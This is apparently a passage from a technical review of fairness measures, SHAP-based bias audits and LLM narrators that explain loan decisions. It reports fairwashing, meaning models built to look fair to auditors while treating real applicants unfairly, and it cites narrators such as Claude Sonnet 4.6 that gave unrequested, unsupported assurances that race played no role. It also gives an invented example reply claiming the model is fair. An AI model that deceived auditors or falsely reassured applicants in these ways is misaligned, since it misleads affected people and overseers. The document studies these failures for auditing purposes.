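Both calculations are correct, and their results differ because more of the men repaid. Someone who thinks a lender should consider only repayment will probably prefer equal opportunity, but someone who thinks women repaid less often because employers underpaid them may object to a measure that takes this difference as given.

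*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) defines two more measures. Equalized odds requires equal approval rates across groups, both among people who repay and among those who do not. The model fails this test because it approves 2 of the 60 women who did not repay (3%) and 11 of the 30 men (37%). Predictive parity requires that approved people in each group repay equally often. The model also fails this test, since 93% of approved women repaid, compared with 82% of approved men. These figures may mean that the model approves men on weaker evidence that they will repay, which a lender reporting only equal opportunity would not reveal.

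A better model could not satisfy every measure. Suppose it met equalized odds, approving a share t of the people who repay and a share f of those who do not, whatever their sex. It would then approve 0.4t + 0.6f of the women and 0.7t + 0.3f of the men. The difference is 0.3(t − f), so the approval rates would be equal only if t equals f, meaning that the model approves good payers no more often than bad ones. Popoola and Sheppard describe a related theorem that statistical parity, equalized odds and calibration (predicted probabilities match what actually happens) cannot all hold when groups differ in how often they repay. A tool can calculate each measure, but people have to decide which one matters.

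### Evidence from many people's attributions

Thousands of SHAP tables together might show discrimination, though a single one cannot. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (Jain, Reddy and Ghosh, 2019) translates the fairness measures into statements about the SHAP values of a protected attribute, such as race. For statistical parity, race should contribute almost nothing to anyone's prediction. For equal opportunity, its contributions should be similarly distributed across races among people with a good outcome.

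One study used SHAP values to measure how much race contributed to predictions on data from COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The researchers had no access to the original model, so they trained a mimic of it. The average size of race's contribution was 0.05, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled the defendants' races at random. Among people who did not reoffend, the distance between the contributions for Black and white defendants was 0.100, compared with 0.012 after shuffling. Being white raised a person's chance of a low risk score. These results are good evidence of bias in the mimic, and the SHAP values also show how much race counted for each person, which approval rates do not.

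However, the method misses proxies. If a model has no input for sex, the SHAP value for sex is always zero, so the lender's model would pass the test for statistical parity while approving twice as many men as women. The method may also attribute to race the effects of features that the original model used, if the mimic uses race but the original does not.

*Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) proposes a test that can detect proxies. It computes SHAP values for many people, leaves out the protected attribute, and trains a second model, the Equal Treatment Inspector, to predict each person's group from the remaining values. If the inspector does better than chance on new people, the test counts the treatment as unequal. The researchers can examine the inspector to find out which features allowed it to predict the groups.

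This is a stricter test than comparing scores. SHAP values add up to the score, so if they have the same distribution for women and men, the scores do too, but the same scores can also come from different SHAP values. For example, a model could subtract 0.10 from women's scores for part-time work and add 0.10 for long service, while doing neither for men. The totals would match, but the inspector could tell the groups apart from their SHAP values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, therefore distinguishes equal outcome from equal treatment.

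The drawback of this strictness is that the inspector could flag almost any useful model, including one that satisfies equal opportunity. In the lender's data, men repaid more often, so features that predict repayment probably differ between the sexes.

### How attributions can hide bias

A developer can also build a biased model that looks fair when explained, which is called fairwashing. Popoola and Sheppard review demonstrations that this works against both SHAP and LIME. Broadly, the model behaves fairly on the queries an auditor is likely to make and unfairly on real applicants. They conclude that no method limited to a model's inputs and outputs can certify that the model's reasoning is fair.

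Their proof sketch assumes that the auditor's queries differ from real applications. This is realistic for SHAP, which usually runs the model on artificial combinations of features, but much less so for an auditor who counts the lender's actual decisions. However, such counts only show whom the model approved, and the claim is about its reasoning. In their example, a model approves two applicants who differ only in protected group, but penalizes one more heavily for debt.

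Attributions can also hide bias without anyone intending it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers a proxy, such as zip code, that is closely correlated with an ordinary feature of similar importance, such as income. Training can then produce a model that relies mainly on one or the other, depending on random settings. In the paper's example, zip code is the third most important feature in one model and the eighth in another. For affected pairs of features, an audit of a single model has about a one-half chance of flagging the proxy, and two independent audits disagree half the time. The paper recommends training many models and combining their attributions.

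This result concerns retraining, so it does not mean that the attributions for the lender's current model change from day to day. But a lender that failed an audit could retrain its model and pass the next one without making its decisions any fairer.

People's judgments of fairness also depend on the kind of explanation they see. In *Explaining Models*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested four kinds on more than 160 online workers. They found that the best kind for exposing unfairness in a whole model may not be the best for exposing unfair treatment of a particular person. Participants' earlier views about algorithms also affected their reactions.

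Attributions are therefore more useful for investigating a known disparity than for showing that none exists. If an auditor finds that the lender approves half as many women as men, attributions may help identify part-time work as a likely source. Auditors still need to count approvals by sex when the SHAP value for sex is small or absent.

### What a fairness tool needs

Explanation software often lacks functions for checking fairness. *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson, 2021) compared four explanation tools, including LIME and IBM's AI Explainability 360, and found that none examined the effect of sensitive attributes. *Revealing Unfair Models by Mining Interpretable Evidence* (Bajaj, Chu and colleagues, 2022) lists three dedicated fairness tools, AI Fairness 360, the What-If Tool and Aequitas, which calculate standard fairness measures once the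 user has supplied the groups or sensitive attributes.

Those group labels are the first requirement. If the lender never recorded sex, it knows only that the model approved 90 of 200 people. No explanation method can divide those 90 into 30 women and 60 men. The lender could ask past applicants to state their sex, but those who reply may not be typical. It could also guess from first names. If the guesses were wrong for a random 10% of each sex, the measured approval rates would be 33% for women and 57% for men, so the gap would shrink from 30 to 24 percentage points. Errors that were less random could distort the gap in either direction.

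When nobody knows which group to examine, a method by Bajaj and colleagues searches for the group with the greatest disadvantage. It measures disadvantage as the approval rate of everyone else minus the group's. For women in the example, this is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. The search might find that the model mainly disadvantages young women. But it can only use attributes in the data, so it does not help if the lender has no record of sex.

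Most measures also require data on outcomes. Statistical parity needs only the decisions, and predictive parity can be calculated from the approved loans, but equal opportunity requires knowing which of all the applicants would have repaid. A lender normally learns this only about people it approves. In the example, the model turned down 12 women who would have repaid, and in ordinary use the lender would never find this out. Alikhademi and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a bank whose owner refuses loans to minorities and so has too little data to prove that they could have repaid.

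Then someone has to choose a measure and decide how large a difference is acceptable. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), which is about language models that classify people, uses statistical parity and counts a model as fair if the difference lies between −τ and τ. Whoever commissions the audit sets τ. The lender's model has a difference of 0.30, so it fails if τ is 0.05.

The lender also needs enough cases. With 100 people of each sex, the 95% margin of error for the difference in approval rates is about 13 percentage points, so a gap of 30 points is unlikely to be chance. But only 40 women and 70 men repaid, so the margin for equal opportunity is about 18 points, and the true rates could easily differ even though both measured rates are 70%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take roughly 650 people of each sex who repaid.

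*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents an efficient way to audit language models, but warns that a model can meet the chosen measure and still cause substantial harm that the measure misses. It recommends reporting how uncertain the result is instead of treating an audit as a test of compliance.

### Asking a narrator about fairness

No tool-calling narrator in the table below has a function that calculates a fairness measure, though some could supply part of the evidence.

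| System | What it can do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| TalkToModel | Select a group, then report its predictions or the model's errors | A fairness measure |
| SimXAI | Report a chosen performance measure | A fairness measure and a way to specify a group |
| Explanation Navigator | Select a group and average its predictions | A fairness measure |

TalkToModel comes closest. In an example from Slack and colleagues, a user asks for the predictions on patients over 30, and the system reports that the model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of them. If the lender's data included sex, someone could ask about women and then men with two commands like this:

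`predict(filter(applications, sex, female))`

The replies would give 30% and 60%, the two figures needed to check statistical parity. But the user has to know that statistical parity is one of several measures of fairness. If she asked only whether the model was fair, the system would have no operation that matched her question.

Xuan and colleagues' Explanation Navigator can average a group's predictions, but an average score is not an approval rate, because two groups can have the same average even if far more people in one score above 0.50. The functions in SimXAI don't take a group as input, but Nguyen and colleagues designed the set so that developers can add more. A fairness function would need the data as well as the code.

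Some recent systems discuss fairness in conversation, but they are meant for developers. *Bita* (2025) describes an assistant that retrieves research on fairness testing, reads a description of the developer's system and lists possible sources of bias, such as neglected groups. The list helps a developer decide what to test, but it does not measure bias in the model. *FairAgent* (2025) goes further by using a language model to help train predictive models to meet a limit on statistical parity or equalized odds. In experiments with the limit set at a difference of 0.05, the system greatly reduced both disparities while keeping accuracy good. The user still has to choose the measure, and the system changes a model in development instead of answering someone whom a finished model has refused.

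A narrator with a fairness tool would also have to present the result clearly. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes a chart for people making parole decisions. It shows the model's overall bias under a selected definition and how much each feature contributes to it. During the design work, participants understood the size and direction of the bias but struggled with a note on its real-world consequences. The applicant would probably need those consequences in plain numbers, such as how many women and men the model approved.

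### Whether the narrator treats groups equally

A fair predictive model can still have a narrator that explains its decisions less well to some people. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested this in the study that produced several of the misreadings described earlier. They took 100 unfavorable decisions from each of the four datasets, which cover credit, employment, students and law school admission. None of the predictive models used protected attributes. The five narrators explained each decision under three conditions: the prompt gave the person's true protected attributes, left them out, or changed one of them, for example from female to male, and kept everything else the same.

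If a difference between groups remains when the attributes are missing, it must come from other facts about the people. If it appears when only the label changes, the label is responsible. The researchers compared accuracy, which features the narrators mentioned, and the balance of positive and negative words, which runs from −1 to 1. They found 59 statistically significant disparities after correcting for the number of tests: 19 in accuracy, 34 in the features mentioned and 6 in tone. Some of the clearest were these:

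| What differed | Narrator and data | Groups | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct direction for the most important feature | GPT-4o mini, employees | Women 37%, men 70% | Other facts |
| Correct choice of the most important feature | GPT-4o mini, credit | Women 65%, men 90% | Other facts |
| A statement that protected attributes played no part | Claude Sonnet 4.6, law school | Non-white 38%, white 12% | Race label |
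| Positive tone | GPT-4.1, students | Boys 0.37, girls 0.44 | Sex label |

The swapped labels make the last two rows convincing. When the researchers relabeled non-white applicants as white, the share of narratives with such a statement fell from 38% to 10%. Relabeling girls as boys lowered the tone of their narratives from 0.44 to 0.36.

The statements about race took up space in narratives limited to 250 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned 14.7% of the less important features to non-white applicants when the prompt gave their race and 28.0% when it did not. One narrative assured the applicant that "your gender and race played no role in this decision", but the prompt had stated only that the model did not use these attributes. Other features could still have acted as proxies for them, so the narrator made a claim about fairness that nobody had asked for and that it lacked the evidence to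 support.

Leaving out the protected attributes removed most of the disparities caused by labels, but not those in accuracy, and in one case it made matters worse. For the women in the employee data, GPT-4o mini stated 95.6% of feature values correctly when the prompt included the protected attributes and 84.2% when it did not. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive narrators, had no significant disparities in accuracy, and none of any kind when the prompt left out the attributes.

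With 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed smaller differences. It used one English prompt template, and nobody asked real applicants how the narratives affected them. Still, it shows that a lender needs to audit the narrator separately from the predictive model.

### Four replies to the applicant

Suppose the applicant asks, "Is the model fair to women?" A narrator that invents an answer might reply, "Yes. The model doesn't use your sex, so it treats men and women equally." The reply is persuasive because the model may not use her sex, but it doesn't follow that the model treats men and women equally. In the lender's test, it approved half as many women as men. If the applicant believed the reply, she might drop a justified complaint.

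A narrator might refuse by saying, "I can't answer that." This doesn't mislead her about the model, but she may take it as evasion, and it doesn't tell her what evidence to ask for.

A narrator that discloses the limits of her explanation could say this:

> I can't tell from this explanation whether the model is fair to women. It covers only your application, and fairness depends on how the model treats many women and men. Even if the model doesn't use sex, other facts about people can stand in for it. You can ask the lender for its approval rates by sex, both overall and among people who repaid.

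This is the best reply if the lender has no group data. It also helps keep her from drawing the wrong conclusion from a missing input.

If the lender has the test results and a tool that can read them, the narrator could give her the figures:

In the lender's test on 200 past applicants, the model approved 30 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men. Among those who repaid their loans, it approved 28 of 40 women and 49 of 70 men, which is 70% of each group. So the model fails a test of equal approval rates for all applicants but passes one for applicants who repaid. It also approved 11 of the 30 men who didn't repay, but only 2 of the 60 women who didn't. The sample was small, and these results can't show whether your own refusal was unfair.

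This reply is much more useful, because she can challenge the lender on specific figures. It is not a yes or no, and the narrator should not turn it into a yes by reporting only the measure the model passes. If the lender has adopted a standard, the narrator can say whether the model meets it and who chose it, though she can still argue that the lender chose the wrong standard.
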